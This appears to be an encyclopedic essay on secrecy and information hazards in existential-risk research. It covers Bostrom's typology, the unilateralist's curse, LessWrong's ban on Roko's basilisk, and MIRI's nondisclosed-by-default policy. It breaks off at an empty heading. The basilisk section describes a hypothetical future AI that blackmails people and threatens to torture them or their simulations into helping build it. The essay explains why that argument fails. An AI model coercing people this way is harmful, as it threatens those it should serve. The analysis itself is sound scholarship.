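# Secrecy and information hazards in existential-risk research organizations

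## Information hazards and the ways research groups restrict ideas

An information hazard, or infohazard, is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a standard example. Governments have long handled such information through classification laws and security clearances. Since about 2010, a handful of private and academic research groups that study how humanity could end have faced the same problem with far fewer formal controls. They have occasionally arrived at ideas they judged too dangerous to publish.

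These groups study existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. The second category includes outcomes that leave people alive, such as a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime. Such large stakes make secrecy tempting. If publishing a paper makes a catastrophe of this kind even slightly more likely, the expected harm can seem to outweigh any benefit to readers. The same reasoning can also favor publication, since a withheld paper might have helped someone prevent the catastrophe.

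The oldest organization is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded about 25 years ago. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, back to him. Many alignment researchers also post their findings on LessWrong, a discussion forum. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005. Sandberg (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recounts that it grew to around 40 staff, including a biosafety team and people working on AI, and closed on 16 April 2024. Conjecture, a younger alignment company, put its internal infohazard policy online in July 2022. On the biology side, small groups and their donors try to prevent pandemics, including deliberately engineered ones. Many of these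 people belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money and effort do the most good. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), perhaps the best-known funder associated with the movement, was also FHI's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The AI and biology groups therefore share some of their money and people, as well as a vocabulary, much of which comes from Bostrom.

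### Bostrom's typology

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) introduced the term "information hazard" and the definition that most later writers use. The definition covers only true information. Bostrom set false information aside because it often does harm in obvious ways. He sorted hazards first by how information passes from one person to another and then by the kind of harm that follows. Three types from the first sorting matter most for research on existential risk.

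A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Even showing that something is possible can help imitators, because they then know that their effort need not be wasted. Removing technical details before publication may not prevent an idea hazard, since a capable reader can supply them.

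An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already known. Bostrom argues that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must search for one that works. If public discussion of defense concentrates on viral attacks, the adversary can infer that viruses are more promising than conventional explosives or chemicals. The better defenders become at finding society's weak points, the more useful their conclusions are to the adversary. Bostrom therefore rejects the common argument that repeating information that is already public can do no further harm.

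Writers disagree about how much public discussion of a danger helps people who want to cause harm. Nonlinear, an organization that helps start projects aimed at the long-term future, collected the arguments in a digest of the literature. One writer in it argues that the world may already be saturated with such information. Because the genomes of pandemic flu strains are openly published, another general remark about pandemics gives a malevolent person almost nothing. Another writer replies that typical criminals and terrorists are not masterminds, and may pick up ideas from others that they would never have had themselves. The digest also mentions the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which had been feasible for years but happened in a cluster after the news publicized it. This case supports the second writer's view, at least for crimes that need little skill, but it is weaker evidence about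 projects that require a laboratory and a trained team.

Bostrom's second sorting, by type of harm, separates hazards that strengthen a particular enemy from what he calls development hazards, where progress in a field produces abilities that are dangerous no matter who holds them. The AI groups mostly fear development hazards. An insight into capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, could bring dangerous systems closer even if every reader had good intentions. Bostrom makes a related point about weapons research. If a country can keep its secrets for only about one generation of weapons, inventing new generations faster doesn't extend its lead and only hurries both sides toward more destructive arms. It may then be better to do less of the research, since hiding the results will fail.

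One of the two warnings Bostrom attached to the typology is that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire. An adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in understanding it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Among the groups described here, the best-known example is LessWrong's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI. Nobody knows how common such backfires are. As Nonlinear's digest points out, lists of famous failures are poor evidence of the rate because they can't be compared with the successful attempts, which go unseen.

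The other warning is that efforts to think about existential risk might do more harm than good, because a researcher who has a good idea will want to share it, and sharing it may create the hazard. Bostrom adds that one "likes to believe" that such work reduces risk on balance, but he offers no evidence for this.

The paper catalogues harms, and Bostrom says he does not try to determine how common or serious they are or how they compare with the benefits of information. Anyone who uses it to justify secrecy has to make that comparison separately. In his closing discussion, he says that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of information may be so large that society still invests too little in it. He also lists a "norm hazard", the danger that convenient exceptions will weaken the fragile habits of seeking and reporting the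 truth, which he says may be the strongest argument for refusing to restrict information at all.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, noted in a 2020 explanation of the concept that the definition of an information hazard requires only a risk of harm. A paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can therefore be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. The group suggested saying "potential information hazard" where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, and it advised against calling all biological research, for example, an information hazard.

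### Harm to the hearer and harm to everyone

Bostrom's definition covers two different situations. In the first, the information harms the person who learns it. A mild example is the ending of a novel, which a reader halfway through would rather not hear. In the second, the information endangers everyone else, while the person who learns it may be unharmed or even better off. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an imaginary recipe for making nuclear weapons from household materials. Any one person might profit by using or selling the recipe, but society would much prefer that nobody knew it.

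Yudkowsky wanted to reserve "infohazard" for ideas that harm the mind of whoever hears them. In *Don’t use ‘infohazard’ for collectively destructive info*, a LessWrong post of July 2022, he wrote that this use had given the word strange and mystical connotations, and he worried about carrying them over to the much more ordinary claim that some facts are dangerous in the wrong hands. He considered "sociohazard" for such facts and settled on "exfohazard". A commenter replied that people in biodefense already used "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense and should be allowed to keep it. *Can knowledge hurt you*, a 2025 explainer, matches "exfohazard" to Sandberg's category of "external information hazards". The new word has had some success, but "infohazard" is still used for both meanings.

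The two kinds of information call for different treatment. A warning label is often enough for information that harms the person who learns it, because that person has every reason to heed the warning. Spoiler tags on internet forums work this way. A warning on a weapon design does not protect the people the weapon could harm, and it may draw the attention of someone who wants to use the design. Protecting others requires keeping such information from people who want it, so somebody has to decide who can be trusted.

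### The unilateralist's curse

The decision becomes harder when many people hold the same information and any of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) begins with a hypothetical case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. When each member of a group can release information alone, the one who most underestimates the harm tends to decide for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

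The arithmetic is short. Suppose that releasing a result would in fact be harmful, and that each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that one particular person gets it right is 1 − p. If the errors are independent, the chance that all N get it right is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person gets it wrong, and releases the result, is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten people each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly releasing an idea, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). That chance rises to 64% with twenty people and 92% with fifty.

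In the paper's own model, p is derived from each person's estimate of the release's value, which equals the true value plus a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single person will judge the release beneficial about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them does so is about half. Nobody in the model is selfish or individually biased toward publishing, but the group is biased because the highest estimate decides the outcome, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse, since the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated what the item was worth.

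The formula depends heavily on errors being independent, but colleagues who trained together and read the same forum posts will tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case where all ten always judge alike, the chance of a wrong release falls from 40% back to 5%. The 40% figure is therefore illustrative, and it probably overstates the danger for a close-knit organization. However, consulting a colleague will not reveal a mistake that everyone has made.

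Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each person should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to follow it.

The most obvious remedy for the unilateralist's curse is to share data and reasoning and try to reach agreement, but with dangerous information, telling the others may itself be the act in dispute. Another is for each person to correct for the curse privately by asking what the release would be worth if everyone else thought it a bad idea. In the paper's worked example, someone deciding alone should act on any estimate of value above zero. When two people can act, the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1, which is one standard deviation of the error in the estimates. The paper acknowledges that few people can do this calculation for a real decision.

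The remaining approach changes people's behavior but not their beliefs, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". People defer to an existing law or institution, or they hold a vote and obey it. If ten people each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that six or more of them wrongly favor release is less than three in a million. Where a vote is impossible, a person can imagine how it would go and act accordingly, without revealing anything. There are precedents in biology. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, which they did at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. After two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help the makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material that could be misused. The paper leaves open who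 should vote. Restricting the vote to people able to release the information excludes others whom the release would affect, as well as people who never acquired the ability because they thought the work was a bad idea.

The curse also works in reverse, which gets less attention in discussions of secrecy. If release requires everybody's consent, any one person can block it, so the most pessimistic member decides. By the same formula, if publishing a paper would be beneficial and each of ten reviewers has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them vetoes it. Bostrom and colleagues call these "spoiler" cases, and their examples include the vetoes of the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. Their paper therefore supports taking the decision away from single individuals, whether they want to publish or to withhold,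 rather than a general rule of silence.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted against them. For example, most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have opposed his leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, builds its case on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that in earlier centuries deference to authority held back so much independent action that the curse may have brought it closer to the right level. That answer makes the principle depend on the setting, since following it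 could make matters worse in a group whose members already hesitate to publish.

### The tools

Groups that decide to restrict an idea have several ways of doing it, most of which they can combine.

- Pre-publication review. Someone other than the researcher considers the consequences before a result goes out. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, describes it as a strong norm or policy of holding serious and informed discussions about the ethics of publishing.
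- Access lists. Only named people may see the material. Under a stricter version, need to know, even colleagues are told only what their own work requires. Every added name makes a leak more likely, by an amount that Conjecture tried to estimate in its written rules.
- Partial release. The group publishes the general finding and keeps back the method, or publishes only the parts that help with defense.
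- Delay. The group holds a result until a safeguard exists or until it has had time to think. Computer security has a norm of this kind: researchers do not publicize a vulnerability before there is a fix.
- Self-censorship. Researchers withhold or avoid an idea on their own judgment, without an order or a formal review. Nobody else may ever learn that there was anything to decide.

Researchers normally publish unless there is a reason not to. An organization can reverse this and make results nondisclosed by default, so that they stay internal unless someone decides to release them. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) treats release as a range of options and notes that the usual practice in AI is often not the most open one. It also points to fields with settled procedures, such as biosafety, where specialist organizations classify microorganisms by level of risk,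 and computer security, where dedicated centers manage the disclosure of sensitive findings. Research on existential risk has had no equivalent body and no agreement on what should be restricted. Even in biosecurity, senior professionals differ on what counts as an infohazard and junior people find it hard to learn what they may say, according to *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, an essay on the effective altruist groups in that field.

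One rule of thumb for choosing among the tools, summarized in Nonlinear's digest, considers how large an effect the information could have and how likely it is that other people already know it or soon will. If the possible effect is small, the researcher can publish. If the effect is large but others will learn the information anyway, secrecy achieves little, and the effort should go into controlling what people do with it, for instance through laws. Restricting the idea itself makes sense only when the effect is large and others are unlikely to know the idea soon. Another entry in the digest frames the decision as the increase in humanity's chance of survival from being better prepared, minus the increase in risk from bad actors who learn something, but nobody can measure either term with any confidence. When in doubt, a group has reason to delay, because it can still publish later but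 cannot make published information secret again.

The weak point in these procedures is that they rely on the judgment of a researcher who has just had an idea and is badly placed to tell how rare or powerful it is. Bostrom ends his paper by sketching two opposite responses to information hazards, one more willing to restrict research and one committed to free inquiry, without choosing between them. The more restrictive response would include less prejudiced outsiders in the deliberations, because scholars are very likely to favor their own fields. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a formal version for alignment research, with four levels of disclosure and a procedure for ruling on claims that something is an infohazard. Most decisions so far have been much less formal.

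### The costs

Secrecy makes errors slower to correct, because people who cannot see an idea cannot point out that it is wrong or already well known. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), a critique from inside the alignment community, describes repeated cases in which someone shared an idea they had called extremely dangerous, and it turned out to have been in the public literature for years, with mixed results. This is one person's experience, but it is plausible, because a researcher who does not plan to pursue an idea has little reason to spend days checking whether it is new.

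Secrecy also reduces outside scrutiny. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) notes that open publication lets outsiders see some of what AI laboratories are doing, which they need to hold the laboratories accountable. Without it, outsiders have to accept the insiders' assurance that anyone who knew the facts would agree with them.

Finally, secrecy can make a group's reasoning insular. A small group that shares its secrets only among its members can mistake their agreement for confirmation, and access to the secrets can become a mark of status. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz discussed this problem in military secrecy in his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*, which Bostrom quotes. He argued that where deeper secrets bring higher status, the people who hold them have a personal interest in concluding that publication would be dangerous.

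## LessWrong's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued in a post that a future AI might have a reason to torture people who had foreseen it but not done enough to bring it about. Yudkowsky, who ran the forum, deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject for about five years. People mostly feared that the argument would harm those who heard it. It became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance. David Langford had already used the word in his 1988 story "BLIT", in which certain images destroy the mind of anyone who sees them.

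Yudkowsky had launched LessWrong in February 2009, and its users regularly discussed the ideas of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Roko's post combined two of those ideas, Yudkowsky's theory of rational decisions and his proposal for what goals an advanced AI should have. It was also about how much people should donate to reduce existential risk, the cause for which the institute raised funds.

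### The argument

The reasoning begins with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version in LessWrong's article *Roko's basilisk*, each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory, the most popular theory among academic specialists, recommends it.

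If a player faces an exact copy of herself, both will make the same choice, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating is better. Causal decision theory still recommends defecting, because neither copy's choice causes the other's. Yudkowsky's alternative, timeless decision theory, lets players cooperate when each knows enough about how the other reasons.

The two players don't have to live at the same time. Roko used this to turn cooperation into blackmail:

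1. Suppose people eventually build an extremely powerful AI that pursues an idealized version of what humanity wants. Yudkowsky called this goal "coherent extrapolated volition".
2. People die every day whom such an AI could have saved, so it would prefer that its builders had finished sooner.
3. The AI cannot change the past, but people in the past can try to predict what it will do. If they expect it to punish those who held back, some of them will work harder and give more.
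4. An AI that takes such predictions into account might therefore commit itself to the punishment. If the person has died by then, it could torture a simulation of them.
5. The threat can only influence someone who has thought of it. Punishing a medieval farmer would achieve nothing, but punishing a person who understood the argument and ignored it might. Reading the post would put the reader in the second group.

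In Roko's version, the likely victims were people who knew about existential risks and gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. He thought this would be unjust and concluded that nobody should build an AI with the goal Yudkowsky had proposed. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's door rather than more donations, Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob. Many later accounts wrongly described the post as an appeal for money.

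### Why the argument fails

Most of the LessWrong users who replied rejected Roko's argument. Their main objection was that the AI would have no reason to carry out the threat. By the time it existed, people would already have donated or not, and torturing them would use up resources without changing anything.

This objection is strong but incomplete, because Roko had assumed an AI that considers more than what its actions cause. If it can make sense to cooperate with a copy whose choice one cannot affect, perhaps it can also make sense to carry out a threat against someone who has already chosen. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in a long discussion of the argument on Reddit in August 2014, and put more weight on what the human would have to know.

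LessWrong's article explains the point with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives first and has Bob's complete source code, so she knows exactly what he will do to her if she disobeys. No human knows a future superintelligence nearly this well, and a vague fear of one is not enough. The AI would do best if people believed its threat and it then didn't carry it out. It would have a reason to follow through only if a person could tell, decades in advance, whether a mind far more capable than their own was bluffing. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they were trying to be.

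A person can also refuse to give in to threats. A blackmailer who can predict the refusal has no reason to make the threat. Yudkowsky has illustrated this with a different case, in which two people must divide $10 and one demands $6, threatening to leave both with nothing. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than $5 on average (5/6 × $6 = $5), so the other person would do better by asking for a fair half.

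Refusing to give in to blackmail is a sensible policy, though nobody has proved this formally. LessWrong's article says that decision theorists have not yet defined a blackmail-free equilibrium, but that nobody has shown that theories like Yudkowsky's give in to blackmail either. One user who discussed the problem during the ban said he did not know how to formally distinguish blackmail from other kinds of bargaining.

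A simpler objection is that an AI that tortures people for giving too little to charity is hard to reconcile with the argument's first step, that the AI pursues what humanity wants. The argument also resembles Pascal's wager, in which a small sacrifice now avoids an enormous punishment later. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, by the anthropologist Beth Singler, examines this comparison. As with Pascal's wager, one can invent a rival that makes the opposite demand, such as an AI that punishes anyone who helped to build the first one. Without a reason to expect one AI rather than the other, a person can't use the threats to decide what to do.

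### The deletion

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in an angry reply to the post, written partly in capital letters. He told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give the blackmailers a motive. He wrote that he was banning the post so that it would not give people horrible nightmares or give future superintelligences a reason to follow through on blackmail.

The first of these reasons had some basis, since Roko had reported that one person at the Singularity Institute was worried enough to have terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky hedged the second. He said he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew the necessary detail, and he wasn't sure he knew it himself. But in the same comment he wrote, "You have to be really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought." Outsiders understandably concluded that he believed the argument.

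One person made this decision, apparently without any review, and he had a stake in the subject because the post criticized his own proposal for an AI's goals. There is no evidence that he deleted it to escape criticism. But later readers could not judge his motive, because the deletion removed the criticism along with the supposed hazard.

The scope of the ban was also unclear. Users asked whether it applied to old comments and private messages, and one complained that it seemed to forbid reposting a deleted comment even with the objectionable part removed. Roko removed the rest of his contributions to the site. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, another user, waitingforgodel, announced a campaign of retaliation. He had threatened to raise existential risk by 0.0001% each time Yudkowsky censored something, by sending emails in support of a law he considered harmful, and he was also building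 a website to republish deleted posts. Yudkowsky kept deleting material despite the threat, consistent with his advice about blackmail.

### Yudkowsky's explanation

In 2014 Yudkowsky said on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's scenario might be right. The idea that a benevolent AI would torture people had seemed so obviously wrong to him that he disregarded it and considered the whole family of similar arguments instead. He feared that some unknown variant might survive the objections. He thought none of the variants would benefit the people who learned of them, so even a small chance of harm was enough reason to delete the post. He added that he had been angry because Roko believed he had found an idea that would cause future AIs to torture people who had thought of it, and had promptly put it on the public internet.

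Yudkowsky gave this account four years after the events, when he had a reputation to repair. It fits reasonably well with the doubts he expressed in 2010, but it leaves out how alarmed he sounded then. In his original comment, he wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences an increased motive to do "extremely evil things". He most likely thought the argument was wrong as stated but was much less sure that related arguments were wrong.

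He also said that people with expert knowledge of an information hazard should never discuss it, even to explain why a particular version fails, because someone might use the explanation to repair it. He wrote his 2014 refutation with "some reluctance" and said he was holding back further objections. This rule made the affair harder to resolve, because an organization that discovers it was wrong about a hazard still can't tell anyone why, and people frightened by the idea have to take the expert's word that there is nothing to fear.

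One user who had seen the thread wrote that he trusted Yudkowsky's judgment because Yudkowsky knew far more about AI. Another had read the post and found it dangerous, and a third urged people to stop reading about the subject. These comments complicate the later claim that LessWrong simply rejected the argument, although someone could agree that the post might be dangerous without believing its conclusion.

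### How the idea became famous

If the ban was meant to keep people from encountering the idea, it failed badly. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a mocking account of it to RationalWiki, a skeptical website, and said that LessWrong's users really believed in the danger. The passage grew into a separate article, *Roko's basilisk*, which was the main source on the affair for several years. *Roko's basilisk* advises readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade", the term for bargains between agents who cannot affect each other, with "prayer". It also notes that LessWrong's users had downvoted and ignored almost all of the many silly extrapolations from the site's ideas. They would probably have done the same with Roko's post.

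Slate brought the story to a much larger audience in July 2014 with an article titled "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". By then, the reported harm had grown. Roko had mentioned one person with nightmares, but *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a critique of ideas about superintelligence, quotes a Slate passage saying that the post had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. The webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk later that year. The musician Grimes put a character named Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 video, and The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* describes how the joke led to her romance with Musk. The ban itself became a selling point, and IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* presents the subject as a banned thought experiment that readers might regret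 learning about.

The ban also made it hard to find out why the argument fails. Yudkowsky had deleted the early objections together with the post, and the user who was trying to define blackmail said his analysis had been deleted too. *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, a summary on the discussion site MetaFilter, reported that Yudkowsky thought the basilisk would not work but would not explain why. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong thread about the comic, users noted that RationalWiki's page topped the search results and suggested that the forum publish its own view. Meanwhile, they could only point newcomers to Yudkowsky's comments on Reddit. The moderators of Reddit's xkcd section removed one of these for breaking a rule about being nice, but later restored it.

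LessWrong users were already discussing the affair fairly openly in 2014. The site published its full article in October 2015. According to a post on 5 October, the ban was no longer in effect, though moderators might still delete low-quality discussions.

Bostrom's warning that clumsy suppression attracts attention fits this case well, but a quiet deletion might have succeeded. One LessWrong user pointed out that Reddit's moderators constantly remove comments without telling the commenters, and hardly anyone notices. Yudkowsky came to a similar view within months. In *Best career models for doing research?*, a December 2010 discussion, he called his attempt at censorship botched and said he should have privately messaged Roko to ask him to take the post down, without explaining himself in public. That might have worked, though at least one user claimed to have a backup of everything ever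 posted on the site.

### The case for the moderator

Yudkowsky had to decide quickly, before anyone had examined the argument carefully. He had a report of one person in real distress, and he saw no benefit to readers that would justify the risk of more. Deleting the post also left him free to restore it later. One user defended the decision by comparing it to safety engineering, where a programmer who finds no security hole in a program still adds protection in case there is one. A critic answered that the programmer should also ask other people to inspect the code, a kind of review that a ban on discussion prevents.

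A researcher close to the Singularity Institute gave perhaps the most balanced verdict at the time. He said Roko's post was partly a garbled version of work he had been doing at FHI and had discussed with Roko. He thought Yudkowsky's intentions were good and that most people would be slightly worse off, on average, for knowing the idea. But he considered the deletion a mistake because it had caused more people to read and think about the post.

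The distress was real, though later accounts exaggerated it. Roko wrote afterward that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a group called the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk and had come to expect eternal torture by a coalition of unfriendly AIs. A few such cases are little evidence of how common the harm is, and the publicity may have exposed more vulnerable people than the original post would have. Still, the cases are a reasonable ground for a moderator to take a post down for a few days while others examine it. The five-year ban is much harder to defend, because the comments Yudkowsky deleted already contained the objections most likely to reassure a frightened reader.

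## MIRI's decision to keep its research private by default

On 22 November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research results private. MIRI was restricting its own work and explained its reasons at length in advance, whereas Yudkowsky, eight years earlier, had suppressed another person's idea and fully explained himself only much later. Executive director Nate Soares called the new policy "nondisclosed-by-default" in a strategy post that several colleagues helped write (Soares, 2018). MIRI would release a result only after an explicit decision to do so, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Soares did not say who would make that decision or how.

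Computer scientists normally put their papers online for anyone to read. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI's decision the most extreme reaction yet to worries about publishing dangerous AI research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the decision was useful if only because other researchers would learn from its consequences. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

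### What MIRI was working on

Until 2017 MIRI mostly worked on mathematical theory, much of it about reasoning systems that are part of the world they reason about. It then began a second program, in which engineers built software to test the researchers' intuitions. The program grew out of ideas by Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. Soares described it only in outline.

The program's most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern AI. Gradient descent gradually adjusts the numbers inside a system to reduce its errors. The result may work very well without anyone understanding how, and Soares thought that a highly capable AI built this way would be too opaque to align. MIRI wanted a method that was just as widely applicable but produced systems people could understand from the start, even if it was no faster or cheaper.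 The program also looked for parts of thinking it could make transparent without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and it ran experiments on alignment problems that MIRI considered deeper than the ones researchers had previously put into software. MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

Soares called the purpose of this research "deconfusion", which he defined as becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity. In 1700 even the best mathematicians were confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can learn concepts that resolve the confusion. He believed people were similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal. He admitted that most outsiders would find the work academic,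 and that MIRI had mainly abstract arguments and few demonstrations to show that the work was important.

He mentioned one concrete result, a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which is about how an agent can trust a successor it builds. He promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually".

Two years later, MIRI (2020) reported that most of its research outside the new program was also private by default. It still published some of that work, including Cartesian frames, a new mathematical description of agents, but warned that its public output was not representative of its research as a whole.

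MIRI was cautious about releasing research for years before it adopted a general rule. Anna Salamon, a board member whom Soares quoted, wrote that it had tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. She noted that it involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. MIRI had taken similar care with timeless decision theory, the theory behind Roko's argument, which was even further from any application. One supporter on LessWrong said MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to disclose logical induction. A longtime donor knew of another result that MIRI had withheld since 2010, and wondered whether everyone had forgotten it.

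When MIRI checked logical induction, it apparently found nothing that justified secrecy, and it published the theory. Soares wrote two years later that machine-learning researchers were not using it. Under the 2018 rule, MIRI no longer had to check every idea, because it could keep an idea private without checking it.

### The reasons

MIRI was in a hurry because Soares saw human-level AI as a likely cause of existential catastrophe, and nobody at MIRI knew how much time was left. Explaining results to outsiders takes time that researchers could spend finding new ones.

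Soares also thought outsiders would gain little from half-formed ideas. He considered MIRI's current research to be, at best, like the hundreds of pages of laboratory notes in which the physicist Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed those discoveries into a few equations, and most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares often met people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why it had done the research, so he doubted that they had benefited much.

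Another reason for privacy was to help researchers focus. Researchers who expect an audience keep translating their ideas into other people's language and worrying about how the work will look. Soares pointed out that isolated people have often done the early work in a science, and that many startup founders find it helpful to operate in secret at first. He did not consider this a major reason by itself. A LessWrong reader who found it persuasive quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that working alone for three years in the 1940s had given him the confidence to ignore mathematical fashion.

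These reasons would apply equally to harmless research, and they support writing fewer papers rather than keeping research secret. A group too busy to write papers can still post its rough notes online, where, as another LessWrong reader pointed out, dedicated people will read them. Soares had two further reasons for keeping the notes private.

One reason was the fear that MIRI's research would lead to capabilities insights. The other was that this fear was already interfering with the research. Soares reported that many researchers, himself included, flinched away from new ideas if they hadn't worked out whether those ideas could make AI more powerful. They usually hadn't, because working that out took a lot of effort. He thought the ideas they were avoiding might include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for.

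MIRI's solution was to hold "closed" retreats and set aside closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing discussed would be shared outside, except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process". Researchers could then have an idea first and consider its dangers later. This could help even if their fears were silly, as Soares said some turned out to be. A commenter who worked on biosecurity recognized the problem from that field, where fear of attention hazards keeps people from publicly discussing how to prevent certain attacks.

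The evidence for the benefit was weak, however. It consisted of researchers' reports that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely. MIRI later observed that small retreats in general seemed to produce unusually good conversations, and presumed that much of their energy came from being novel and limited in time. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the retreat format rather than from confidentiality. Wider brainstorming may also have produced more ideas without producing better ones, and people who weren't there couldn't check the quality.

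### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

The argument about danger depends on a contrast between two mathematical discoveries. Soares used them to illustrate what might happen if MIRI succeeded.

The first is interval arithmetic. Computers store most numbers only approximately, and small errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic tracks these errors by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. For example, if a quantity lies between 2 and 3, its square root lies between about 1.41 and 1.74, rounding outward to be safe. The method guarantees that the error is no larger than the user thinks, but it doesn't make calculations faster. Discovering it would make arithmetic safer without any risk of helping others build more powerful AI. Soares wrote that if MIRI's results turned out to be like this, MIRI should distribute them as widely as possible and encourage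 AI developers to adopt them.

The second is probability theory. Probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms, even though a programmer can build a system that recognizes cats in photographs without thinking much about probability. A mathematician working on probability centuries ago could not have foreseen its use in machine learning. If MIRI's results were like probability theory, publishing them might eventually speed up the development of dangerous AI.

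Soares thought both outcomes were plausible and that MIRI could not tell in advance which it would get. An insight's consequences might take five or ten years to appear. He concluded that MIRI should be conservative about releasing information and accept potentially very long delays. Waiting would also let MIRI choose whether to share a finding with everyone or only with other careful groups.

The contrast shows that harmless-looking theory can have powerful applications, but not how often this happens. One could use the same argument to withhold almost any deep result in mathematics, and it doesn't establish when the secrecy should end. Soares wrote that many insights near alignment are "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", but nobody can prove an idea harmless if its applications are unforeseeable. In practice MIRI would have to release some results while still unsure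 whether they were harmless, as it had done with logical induction.

The argument is also somewhat at odds with the need for haste. Speed matters most if dangerous AI is only a few years away, but in that case an abstract theory has little time to influence how people build it. Soares recognized this, writing that MIRI's work was less likely to affect capabilities if existing methods were already close to human-level AI. But his colleagues disagreed about how much time was left, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if there was very little.

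Later events made the short timeline look more likely. After OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, some people at MIRI thought that developers might need few or no further algorithmic advances to build a world-destroying AI. By Soares's own reasoning, this makes it less likely that publishing MIRI's theory would have done harm. He could not have known this in 2018, and it was reasonable to be cautious under uncertainty. Still, the benefit of the secrecy was probably smaller than it seemed at the time.

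### The predicted costs

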